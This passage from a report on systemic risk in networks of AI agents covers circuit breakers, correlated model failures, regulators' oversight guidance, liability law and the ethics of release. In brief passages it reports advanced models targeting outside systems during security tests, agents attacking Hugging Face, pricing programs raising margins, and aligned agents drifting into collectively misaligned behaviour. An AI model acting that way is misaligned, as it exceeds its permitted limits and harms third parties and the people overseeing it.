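After the 2010 crash the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any share whose price moved 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. From 2013, exchanges replaced this with price bands, which prevented a single mistaken order from pushing a share down to a penny. Most large shares could trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes, with wider bands near the start and end of the day. If the price stayed at the edge of the band for 15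 seconds, trading stopped for five minutes.

The bands worked less well on 24 August 2015, when they caused 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, and traders could not tell what a fund was worth while some of those shares were not trading. One fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by 26%, although the index was down only about 5%. Each halt followed its rule, but together the halts removed information that traders needed. Halting one service in an agent network could similarly disable others that rely on its data.

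Market-wide halts had a clearer test in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Under the American rule, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall brings another pause, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% limit stopped trading on four days that month, and on three of them the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. The halts could give people time to check their positions and find buyers, but they could not change the bad news, so the lower closes do not mean that they failed.

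### Rushing to beat a halt

A trading halt can also cause the fall it is meant to stop. In a 1994 theoretical model, the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed that traders who fear a halt may sell early, which pushes the price towards the limit that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's experience in January 2016 looks like an example of traders rushing to sell before a halt. Its new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January trading hit the first limit, resumed after the pause and hit the second within about two minutes. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. The limits were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell at once. In the United States, where the limits are further apart, exchanges and trading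 firms that reviewed the March 2020 halts found little sign of such a rush. But the reviewers included the organisations that run the system, and a rush to beat the halt is hard to distinguish from a real panic.

AI agents could rush too, especially if they have instructions to finish before a deadline and can read the published limit. A marketplace can reduce the incentive to rush by slowing traffic gradually as it approaches the limit, so that agents are not racing to act before a sudden cutoff.

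### Breakers without an exchange

The open web lacks three things that make halts effective in finance. It has no central venue, so if one marketplace stops trading, agents can take their business, and any fault they carry, to the next. It also has no common price whose fall signals trouble everywhere, and no party that can stop all activity.

Some breakers work without any of these. Software engineers use the same term for a small program that stands between an agent and a service. It might block calls for a minute after five failures in a row, then let one through and resume only if that call succeeds. Suppose a booking site can handle 1,000 requests a second and usually receives 900. A brief fault makes every request fail, and each agent tries three more times. The site now gets up to 3,600 requests a second and stays overloaded after the original fault has gone. If every agent had a breaker,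 most would wait before trying again. The waits should vary randomly in length so that the agents do not all return in the same second.

Deployers have little incentive to install such breakers, since much of the benefit goes to others. A platform can give them a stronger one by sending a "slow down" reply, which web standards already provide for, and blocking agents that ignore it. Local breakers work against overload but not against false information. If a listing wrongly describes a machine as quiet, it still loads normally, so the breaker has no error to count.

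Platforms could instead watch for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and password changes. A sudden rise in deletions is a better reason to intervene than a rise in messages. The platform can then block deletions while letting agents continue to read and draft.

### Models that fail together

Isolating agents does little to prevent correlated failure, in which many agents fail in the same way at once because they share a model, a tool or data. The flaw does not have to spread, because the agents have it from the start.

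Suppose each model has a 1% chance of a disabling fault in a given year. If every agent uses the same model, there is a 1% chance that they all fail. If the agents are split equally among three models whose faults are independent, there is about a 3% chance that at least one model fails, but only a one-in-a-million chance that all three do. Using several models therefore makes failures more frequent but smaller, while the average share of agents that fail stays at 1%.

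Running agents on different models can also stop a fault from spreading. In the earlier example, each case caused four others. If the fault passes only between agents that run on the same model, and contacts are random, splitting the agents equally among five models cuts that number to 0.8, so the outbreak dies out.

Both calculations are too optimistic, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing independently among three equally tempting wrong answers would match about 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The study used test questions rather than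 agents at work, so it does not show how often agents would fail together in a crisis.

If half of each model's faults in the example were common to all three, the chance of a total failure would be 0.5% instead of one in a million. Using three suppliers instead of one would then only halve the risk. AI Standards Lab made a similar point in its response to the FSB's draft, writing that "diversifying vendors does not necessarily diversify failure modes". It noted that if several banks assess borrowers with the same algorithm, a person rejected by one bank will be rejected by all of them. A supervisor can check for shared faults by giving each model the same difficult cases and counting how often they fail on the same ones.

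Diversity also has drawbacks. A firm has to test and maintain several systems, and some may be worse than the best one available. Diversity can also help attackers who need only one way in, since a firm that uses three models gives them three chances to find a flaw. It therefore suits a service that can survive losing a third of its agents, such as customer support, much better than a store of secrets, which a single breach can expose.

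### What financial authorities ask for

In her speech on 30 June 2026, Breeden suggested exploring circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that agents that respond alike to the same trigger could make a crisis worse. The Bank is running simulations with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which design features lead agents to herd.

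Breeden also thought it unrealistic to have a person check every action an agent takes. A rough calculation supports her. If a bank's agents take 20,000 actions a day and each check takes two minutes, the bank needs about 84 people checking actions for eight hours a day. One person could do the work if only the riskiest 1% of actions needed approval.

The FSB took this selective approach in the final version of its 12 recommended practices, published on 15 October 2026. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB dropped its earlier suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*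 (2026) reports the FSB's view that an agent's capabilities may change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A trigger that was once strict enough may therefore become too loose.

The June draft's examples of such controls included approval by one or two people for transactions above a certain value. It also advised firms to look for reviewers who approve everything. Value limits work well against a single large error, but they can miss many small actions that add up. If the agents of five million customers each move £2,000 out of the same bank in one afternoon, £10 billion leaves without any transfer reaching a £10,000 limit. AI Standards Lab suggested that supervisors consider monitoring for similar model behaviour across firms, which no single firm's controls can detect.

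InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the final practices also cover dependence on a few AI suppliers, continuity of service and, where appropriate, exercises based on AI-related scenarios. In August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, had urged firms to prepare for disruption that hits several of them at once or affects a technology they share. Martin's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (2026) links that warning to recent incidents in which advanced models targeted outside systems during security tests.

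Recovery matters because some failures will get past every limit. Breeden asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions, as under a Ukrainian programme launched in 2022 during the war. She also asked whether key firms should keep a completely separate backup or be able to rebuild their main systems from bare machines. A separate backup helps little if it runs on the same model as the system it replaces.

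### False alarms and halted services

Stopping agents can do harm. If only 3% of alarms are genuine, as in the earlier example of hourly checks, halting agents automatically is worthwhile only if a justified halt prevents at least 32 times as much damage as a false one causes. That may be true for a system that can empty bank accounts, but is unlikely for one that recommends restaurants.

A breaker can have several stages, so that a false alarm causes less disruption. The FSB's draft describes kill switches that range from complete shutdown to a gradual handover from agents to people. A hospital whose agents order medicines could first limit unusually large orders, then require a pharmacist's approval, and stop the agents only as a last resort. A full halt should end after a fixed time unless somebody renews it, because wards that can manage for an hour without new orders may run short after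 two days.

The handover works only if staff still know how to do the job. AI Standards Lab raised this risk in its response as skill atrophy. A hospital could hold regular drills in which pharmacists place the orders themselves, and time how long they take to catch up.

Restarting a service needs as much care as stopping it. If the service normally receives 1,000 requests a minute, a 15-minute halt can leave 15,000 waiting, and letting them all through at once may trip the breaker again. The operator should release them in small batches and discard any that are out of date.

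People can also trigger a breaker deliberately. On the busiest day of a sale, a seller could send enough strange traffic to make a marketplace shut out a competitor's agents. Requiring several independent signs of trouble would make this harder, but it would also delay some justified halts. An operator that halts the wrong agent may be sued for lost sales, but one that waits too long may be sued by everyone the fault has affected. Unless the law makes clear how courts will judge these decisions, operators are likely to base their limits on which kind of lawsuit they fear more.

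## Assigning responsibility when no single party caused the harm

Lawsuits over a network failure are hardest to decide when every party followed its own rules. Suppose a parcel depot, a battery operator and a data centre share an industrial estate with a fish wholesaler. The first three each have an agent that buys electricity on a local market, pausing when the price is high and restarting when it falls. Each of these three firms may draw up to 4 megawatts, and a safety switch cuts the estate's power at 10. These limits are normally safe because the firms rarely need full power at the same time.

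One evening the price rises and all three agents pause. With so little demand the price collapses, so all three restart in the same minute and draw 12 megawatts. The switch cuts the power for 14 hours. The wholesaler loses £900,000, of which £720,000 is spoiled fish and £180,000 is profit on orders it cannot fill that week. The logs show that every agent kept within its own firm's limits.

### Who is to blame

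In a 1980 article, the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the term "problem of many hands" for the difficulty of saying who is morally responsible for a government decision when many officials contribute to it. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known nothing, and blaming the organisation as a whole, because that excuses its members. He judged each person by what they contributed and whether they had a good excuse, such as unavoidable ignorance, and did not divide responsibility by the number of people involved.

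On the estate, an investigator would ask what the engineer who wrote the depot's price rule and the manager who approved it should each have known. The main objection is that everybody may have a good excuse. In later work, Thompson put more weight on the people who design and oversee an organisation, but nobody designed or oversees the estate's network of agents.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, and control requires some ability to predict what it will do. As a machine changes through experience, its maker and operator gradually lose this ability. Society then has to give up such machines or accept some harms for which it cannot fairly blame anyone.

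Critics reply that releasing an unpredictable machine is itself a decision, and that whoever makes that decision can be held responsible for the results. Under English law, the keeper of a tiger is already liable if it escapes and hurts someone, however carefully they locked the cage. This argument works well for machines that people know to be dangerous, but it is less convincing for the depot, whose agent only decides when to charge vans and did harm only in combination with two others.

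The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was concerned that people too easily blame the human closest to an automated system, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This seems to have happened after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

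But investigators also found that the driver had been looking at her phone. The main difficulty with Elish's idea is that people near a machine are sometimes careless, and calling them all crumple zones would excuse the careless ones. It is still worth checking how much control a person really had. If a night technician at the depot had approved the agent's price limits with one click, its managers might be tempted to blame the technician.

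In 2016, the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed separating responsibility from fault for harms that arise from many actions, each of them morally neutral. By default, everyone whose action helped to cause such a harm would bear full responsibility for it, whatever they knew or intended, though there could be grounds for exceptions. If everyone knows this rule in advance, they have a reason to watch what the others are doing and to improve the network.

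Under this proposal, all three firms on the estate would be responsible for the whole loss. This treats a trivial contributor like a major one, and almost anyone can count as a contributor, including the wholesaler, whose own freezers were also drawing power. The proposal is too harsh as an account of who deserves blame, but it is more plausible as a rule about who has to repair the damage, and some areas of law already work in a similar way.

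### Proving negligence

To win a negligence claim in England, the wholesaler would have to prove that a firm owed it a duty of care, that the firm took less care than a reasonable one would have, and that this caused the damage. The damage must also be of a kind that a reasonable firm would have foreseen. It is enough that such a firm would have foreseen that a sudden surge could cut off a neighbour's power, even if nobody predicted that three agents would restart in the same minute.

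The wholesaler would have some evidence of this. Since 2022, UK rules have required most new charge points for homes and workplaces to wait a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before responding to a price change, so that thousands do not switch on at once. The rules exempt rapid chargers, which the depot uses. Obeying the law is not a complete defence to negligence, so a court could still decide that the depot should have known of the danger and added a delay. The battery operator and the data centre would have a stronger defence.

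Causation is simple here because any two firms draw at most 8 megawatts, so the power would have stayed on without the third. If the switch had tripped at 7 megawatts, each firm could say that the other two would have caused the power cut anyway. The UK Supreme Court discussed a similar puzzle in 2021, in which 20 people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. The judges thought it still seemed right to call each person's effort a cause. However, that case concerned the wording of insurance policies during the pandemic, so a court might not apply the same reasoning to negligence.

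Even if the wholesaler won, it would not recover all its losses. In 1972 the Court of Appeal heard a claim against contractors who had cut a power cable and stopped a steelworks' furnace. The steelworks recovered compensation for the damage to the metal in the furnace and the lost profit on that metal, but not for the lost profit on four more batches that it could not make without electricity. The wholesaler could likewise claim £720,000 for the fish but not £180,000 for the lost orders.

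English courts rarely award compensation in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant had taken on some responsibility to the claimant, for instance by giving advice. This matters a great deal for agent networks because many agents handle money and information rather than goods. A small seller that lost £900,000 because other firms' agents pushed it down a marketplace's rankings would probably have no claim in negligence, even if it could prove exactly how the loss happened.

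### Claims about defective software

Strict product liability removes the need to prove carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider whether it can keep learning after its release, and the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to connect to it. A claimant could therefore argue that a charging agent was defective because it made no allowance for other agents.

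The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

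The wholesaler could not use any of this, even if the estate were in the EU. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, or the loss of private data. A neighbour whose home freezer failed might have a claim, but against the company that made the agent, not the depot that used it. The maker could defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. Makers will probably rely on it where agents interact in a new way.

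The UK has not adopted the directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 leaves it unclear whether software is a product, and the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, began a review in 2025.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier. If a claimant had proved that a company was at fault, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's behaviour. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, which left negligence to national law. The proposal would have done little for the wholesaler, who would still have had to prove fault.

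### Dividing the loss, or spreading it

If the court found all three firms negligent, they would be jointly and severally liable, so the wholesaler could collect the full £720,000 from any of them. The firm that paid could then recover a fair contribution from the others. Suppose the court set the depot's share at 50%, the battery operator's at 30% and the data centre's at 20%. If the depot were bankrupt, the other two would have to cover its half in proportion to their own shares. The battery operator would pay £432,000 and the data centre £288,000, twice what each would have paid otherwise.

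This is hard on large firms but better than leaving the loss with the wholesaler, which had no part in the agents' trading. It also gives large firms a reason to check whether the start-ups they connect to could pay for an accident. Some will refuse to deal with any small firms, even careful ones.

Joint and several liability does not help victims when the court finds nobody at fault, but a compensation fund can still pay them. International agreements on oil spills from tankers make the ship's owner liable without fault up to a limit, and require the owners of larger tankers to carry insurance for that liability. A fund paid for by companies that receive oil covers further losses, also up to a limit. Victims have to prove that the oil caused their loss, but not that anyone was careless.

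A fund for agents could work similarly. If 10,000 deployers each paid £300 a year, it would have £3 million a year, enough to cover three losses the size of the wholesaler's and £300,000 in running costs. The wholesaler would have to show that the agents' combined behaviour, and not a worn-out switch, caused the power cut. But a flat fee would give deployers no reason to be careful, so the fund might charge more to those with many outside connections or a record of accidents.

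Compulsory insurance ensures that a liable firm can pay, but it does not decide who is liable. Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer has to pay the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. On the estate, each firm's insurer might pay a third of the loss at once and argue with the others afterwards. Of the available tools, this one would probably suit the wholesaler best, because it would have its money while the insurers' experts were still studying the logs.

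### What UK regulators expect of deployers

UK regulators have ruled out blaming the software as an excuse. On 30 October 2026 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications, published a joint statement on personal AI agents. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing law applies to such agents. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the regulators warn in the statement that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it".

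A Canadian tribunal took the same view in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about refunds, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

The principle is easiest to apply when one agent harms one customer. A later DRCF report, also summarised by Lewis Silkin, recognises that responsibility is harder to establish when several agents are involved. On the estate, the principle would make three firms each answerable for an agent that had worked as intended. The wholesaler would still need to bring one of the claims above.

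In finance, the FCA has gone further by addressing individual senior managers in *Our approach to Agentic AI*, its guidance for firms and technology providers, published on 24 November 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that these managers must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks of AI in their part of the business and to oversee it effectively. They and their firm remain responsible even if another company supplies the agent. The FCA can respond to breaches with fines, public censure, bans on individuals and prosecution.

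This should make it harder to use junior staff as a moral crumple zone, because the FCA will ask what the senior manager did. It also reduces the problem of many hands inside a firm. In October the FCA had found firms that introduced AI tools before deciding who would oversee them. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* explains that when problems appeared, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions.

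It is less certain how far a manager has to look beyond the firm. In the earlier example of five banks whose agents move savings to the best rate, each bank could test its own agent and find nothing wrong. The FCA expects firms to understand the controls they need "in real time and in stress situations". A supervisor could reasonably take this to include what happens when other banks' agents respond to the same rate cut. But the guidance also relies on the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. A manager could argue that nobody in their position would have foreseen a run on another bank.

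The Paypers adds that firms should prepare for customers' agents by working out how to recognise an agent, what it has permission to do and what they might owe if they accept its payment instructions. A bank could therefore be responsible for how it deals with a customer's agent even if it has never deployed one itself.

Responsibility can shift again when a supplier updates its product. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that lets an outside agent check order status. If an update also lets the agent request refunds, the retailer may have taken on a risk it never assessed. The contract should settle beforehand who can switch on such a feature. A contract can also divide losses between the firms that sign it, but this would not have helped on the estate, where the firms had no contract with each other or the wholesaler.

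Other countries have not solved the problem either. Mohanty (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, lists liability first among five unresolved issues because there is no settled way to divide it among the companies behind an agent. In October the Data Security Council, an Indian industry body, published a guide that divides liability partly according to who hosts and controls the model. Das (2026), in *Data Security Council unveils India-specific agentic AI liability guide*, quotes its warning that firms that control their own systems lose their "external liability shield". This follows ordinary legal logic, but it could lead a firm to choose a supplier's sealed product over a system its own staff can inspect and stop.

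### What insurers will cover

Many business liability policies were written before AI agents existed and do not mention them, so insurers may have to pay for losses they never priced. Some insurers have started to exclude these losses. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were seeking regulators' permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them yet. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional general liability clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

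Insurers worry less about one very large claim than about thousands of claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing £900,000 in a year. If the losses are independent, it can expect about 100 claims costing £90 million, and will very rarely have more than 130, which would cost £117 million. If all the firms use the same model and fail together, the average cost is still £90 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £9 billion in the other. It would have to hold or borrow far more money to promise the same cover.

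A few insurers do sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla introduced a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The policy could pay if, for instance, a chatbot's rate of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. An insurer prices such cover by testing the tool and estimating how likely it is to deteriorate, which works for a single product with a measurable error rate. The agents on the estate were performing as well as ever when the power failed, so a policy that pays only for a drop in performance would not have covered the loss.

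Insurers have published little about what they charge to cover AI agents, and there are too few past claims to base a price on. The FCA has recommended that firms consider insurance against cyberattacks, and Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) suggests that they check whether they can get suitable cover at an affordable price. A legislature should check the same thing before making insurance compulsory, because if insurers refuse to sell it, the requirement becomes a ban on deploying agents.

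After IRA bombings in London in the early 1990s, insurers withdrew cover for terrorist damage to commercial property. In 1993 the insurance industry and the government set up Pool Re, in which insurers share such losses and the Treasury lends money if the pool runs out. A similar pool could make insurance available for correlated AI failures, but taxpayers would carry part of the risk. The pool should at least charge higher premiums to firms that all depend on the same model.

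### Whether liability makes firms careful

A common argument for liability seems to fail for agent networks. The argument is that firms take more care when they have to pay for the harm they cause, but a firm cannot guard against an accident it cannot imagine. Negligence law in particular gives little help, since a firm pays nothing for harm it could not have foreseen.

The economist Steven Shavell provided the basis for a reply in 1980 by distinguishing how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. A driver, for example, can drive more slowly or less often. Under a negligence rule, careful drivers pay for none of the accidents they cause, so they have no reason to drive less. Under strict liability they pay for all of them, so they skip journeys that are not worth the risk.

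A deployer can similarly limit how many outside agents it connects to without knowing what might go wrong, as long as it knows roughly how often accidents happen. Suppose a firm's first connection brings in £4,900 a year and each further one brings in £100 less. If the firm never pays for accidents, it will keep adding connections until the 50th, which earns nothing. Now suppose each connection has a 1-in-600 chance per year of causing a £900,000 loss, which averages £1,500 a year. A firm that has to pay for these losses will stop at 35 connections.

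That is still a lot to know about a new technology. Insurers could estimate the rate from claims across many firms and reflect it in their premiums, but in the first years those premiums would be largely guesswork. Liability also has less effect on firms that cannot pay. If the firm in the example has only £100,000 and no insurance, it can lose an average of at most £167 a year on each connection, and it will stop at 48 connections. This is a strong reason to make insurance compulsory, provided the premium rises with the number of connections.

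Sharing the loss weakens the incentive too. Suppose the estate's power cut had a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, so its average cost was £900 a year. Any one of the three firms could have prevented it by adding a random delay before its agent restarted. The delay would have cost that firm £400 a year, because the price of electricity would have risen again by the time the agent restarted. If each firm expects to pay a third of the loss, the delay saves it only £300 a year, so no firm installs one.

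Floridi's rule would solve this problem if it applied to money. Each firm would face the full £900, so each would rather install the delay than leave the risk in place. But the three firms would pay £2.7 million in total for a £900,000 loss, and the extra £1.8 million would have to go somewhere, perhaps to a compensation fund. The firms might also abandon worthwhile connections, since they would be charged three times for the same harm.

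A negligence rule does better here if the court knows about the delay. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. A firm that failed to spend £400 to prevent £900 of expected harm would be careless under that test, so each firm would have a good reason to install the delay. Negligence therefore works well for enforcing known precautions, but strict liability is better at limiting the number of connections, so a legislature could use both.

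The best evidence that strict liability changes behaviour comes from older industries. American employers pay for injuries at work whether or not they were at fault, and larger firms with more accidents pay higher insurance premiums. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that deaths at work would have been more than 20% higher without this system. However, employers and insurers had decades of data on falls and machinery. Nobody has comparable records for agent networks, so the effect there could be much smaller.

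Customers can also punish careless firms. In a survey Lewis Silkin cites, 60% of consumers said they would stop using an AI shopping agent after one mistake. But the wholesaler was not a customer of any of the three firms, and a buyer misled by forty reviews may not know which agent to stop using.

Liability can even make firms less open. Detailed logs give claimants evidence against the firm that kept them, so its lawyers may advise it to record less. A law could remove the advantage of recording less by requiring logs and letting courts presume that any logs a firm cannot produce would have counted against it. On the estate, the data centre would then have a reason to keep records showing exactly when its agent restarted.

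## What ethicists can contribute and how they can apply pressure

Ethicists can help to answer whether firms should connect their agents to a market whose collective behaviour nobody can forecast. A court would not settle that question by deciding whether three such firms must pay for a fish wholesaler's spoiled stock. Ethicists can also press companies and authorities to act on the answer. Such pressure has sometimes coincided with real changes, but proving that it caused them is usually hard.

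### Releasing agents without a forecast

Supporters of the precautionary principle hold that when an activity might cause grave harm, uncertainty about the harm does not justify going ahead. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a limited version in 2006. He asked when it makes sense to compare options only by their worst outcomes and choose the one whose worst outcome is least bad. His main conditions were that nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes, that the people deciding have little to gain beyond what the safe option gives them, and that the other options could end in disaster.

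Agents that move savings to whichever bank pays the most interest come close to meeting all three conditions. Nobody knows how likely they are to cause a bank run, each customer gains only a little interest, and a run could be disastrous. An agent that books restaurant tables does not meet them, because even its worst outcome would be minor. Gardiner's argument is therefore a reason to hold back some agents but not others.

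Some people want broader bans. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues for outlawing large swarms because people can keep track of perhaps ten agents at most. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* quotes David Krueger, whose organisation Evitable wants a moratorium on AI development. A thousand companies with nine agents each could all obey Davenport's limit and still form a network of 9,000 agents. The limit would also miss small networks like the one at the German petrol stations, where two pricing programs were enough to raise margins.

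The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more broadly that precaution forbids every option, because refusing a technology is risky too. PYMNTS reports a similar warning from the FSB that banks without AI may become worse at detecting cyber threats. Sunstein's objection works against a rule that forbids all risk, but it is weaker against Gardiner's version, which applies only when the safe option is tolerable.

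Those who favour release argue that no one learns how a network behaves by waiting, and that people who would have benefited go without. The benefits could be large. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) cites a McKinsey forecast that generative AI will be worth $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year once agents are widespread.

Learning has a value that one can calculate in a simple case. Suppose a network of shopping agents has a 70% chance of bringing £10 million in benefits and a 30% chance of causing £50 million in losses. Releasing it in full loses an average of £8 million:

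0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8

If the deployers first try the network at 1% of full size, the trial loses an average of £80,000. If the trial always reveals a harmful network, they can then release only the good ones and gain an average of £7 million. But if it misses half of the harmful networks, those cause average losses of £7.5 million, which is more than the gain. A trial could well miss them, because a network that is stable with 200 agents may become unstable with 300. Shoppers might also receive all the benefits while small sellers bear all the losses, and the average would not show this.

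A middle position makes release depend on whether people can undo the harm, whether those exposed have agreed to the risk, and who bears the loss. In 2016 the philosopher Ibo van de Poel described introducing a new technology as an experiment on society and proposed 16 conditions for it, including containing hazards, expanding gradually and giving those exposed a say in how the experiment runs. Another philosopher, Sven Ove Hansson, proposed in 2003 that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger each other, for instance, but most of them benefit from being able to drive. The fish wholesaler got nothing from its neighbours' electricity trading, so under Hansson's rule the neighbours should have given it a share of the savings or guaranteed it quick compensation.

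Consent is difficult to obtain on this scale. If every neighbour could refuse, one of them could block something that helped all the others, so van de Poel also relies on approval by a democratic body. Reversing a release can also do harm. Gabriel and colleagues recall a 2023 update to the companion chatbot Replika that changed its model and restricted erotic role play. The update reportedly devastated many users, because their AI partners no longer seemed the same. Before people come to depend on an agent, its deployer should therefore plan how to withdraw it.

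The middle position is the most convincing, since it allows the restaurant agent, holds back the savings agent and takes account of who would be hurt. However, it assumes that somebody decides whether to release the network, when each deployer only adds an agent or two. If a network becomes unstable above 250 members, the owners of the 20th agent and the 251st do the same thing with very different results. Gabriel and colleagues recommend staged deployment with trusted testers, but a company that does this carefully still learns little about what other companies are adding that week. Deployers should at least find out what they are joining and tell others what they add, and a platform or regulator then has to judge the total.

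### Restraint among rivals

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but ten carry on and come home with a catch, so fewer captains may turn back next time. Similarly, agents that respect human values may lose out to agents that don't, and so far there is no equivalent of a harbourmaster, fines or reputations to keep the others in line. Bariach and Law still consider it essential to train safe agents, but they want equal investment in the conditions under which agents interact.

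Some evidence suggests that aligning each agent is not enough to make a group of agents behave well. Anthropic found that organisations of individually aligned agents (ones whose behaviour fits their developer's intended values when they act alone) tend to make trade-offs that a single agent would not. The gap was much smaller with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had specifically tested for safety as an agent, so better training may solve part of the problem. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which pressure to conform drove aligned agents into stable misaligned states.

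It is also unclear whose values should govern when agents acting for different principals interact. Gabriel and colleagues want agents to respect users' well-being and society's norms as well as the wishes of users and developers. As a starting point, they suggest that an agent should do nothing that would be illegal for its user to do, though they accept that the law doesn't cover every case. Norms can also conflict, as when two models had learned different but equally sensible ways to make room for an ambulance. A marketplace could avoid most of these disputes by enforcing a few common rules, such as a ban on false claims about a product, and leaving everything else to the principals.

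An AI agent's loyalty to its user raises a problem that lawyers have long dealt with. A solicitor in England works for the client but must not mislead the court, even if a lie would win the case. A shopping agent could similarly haggle hard for its user without inventing a rival offer. But users might then switch to a more ruthless agent, as in the fishing example. The solicitors' rule holds despite this pressure because it also binds the other side's lawyers.

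Some philosophers would consider the group itself an agent. In Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026), the philosopher Christian List discusses his theory that collectives such as companies and states are best understood as agents with goals. This theory fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which largely shared an aim, better than it fits buyers' and sellers' agents, which have opposing goals. Whether or not a network counts as an agent, it has no directors to persuade and no money to pay compensation, so ethicists still have to direct their demands at people and organisations.

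### People who never chose to deal with agents

Nobody authorises the prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of agents' bargains, even though people authorise their own agents' bargains. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, therefore asks who can challenge those terms. Even people who have agents may not notice that they are losing out. He describes a December 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's agents traded 69 employees' belongings for a week. Some runs assigned people a stronger or weaker model at random. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one, yet people with weaker agents rated their deals as almost equally fair. This was a small test among one company's staff, but it suggests that a regulator should not treat a lack of complaints as proof of fairness.

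People without an agent may do worse still. Baronchelli cites research by Laurito and others in which AI assistants chose between comparable products or academic papers and favoured descriptions written by language models more than human judges did. A job applicant who writes her own letter could therefore be at a disadvantage if an agent draws up the shortlist. Agents can also harm people who have no dealings with them. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, argue that public debate needs independent voices, and that it loses them when one operator can speak through thousands of invented people.

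Using a service is weak evidence of consent when there is no alternative. Suppose a doctor's surgery releases 40 routine appointments at 8 a.m. and patients' agents take them all within two seconds. A woman who phones a minute later has lost to agents she never agreed to compete with. The surgery owes her a fair chance, which it could provide by drawing lots among everyone who asks before 8.30, whether by phone or through an agent. It also owes her access to a person who can correct mistakes. On the open web, there may be nobody with the authority to hold such a draw or correct mistakes.

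### What different kinds of pressure have changed

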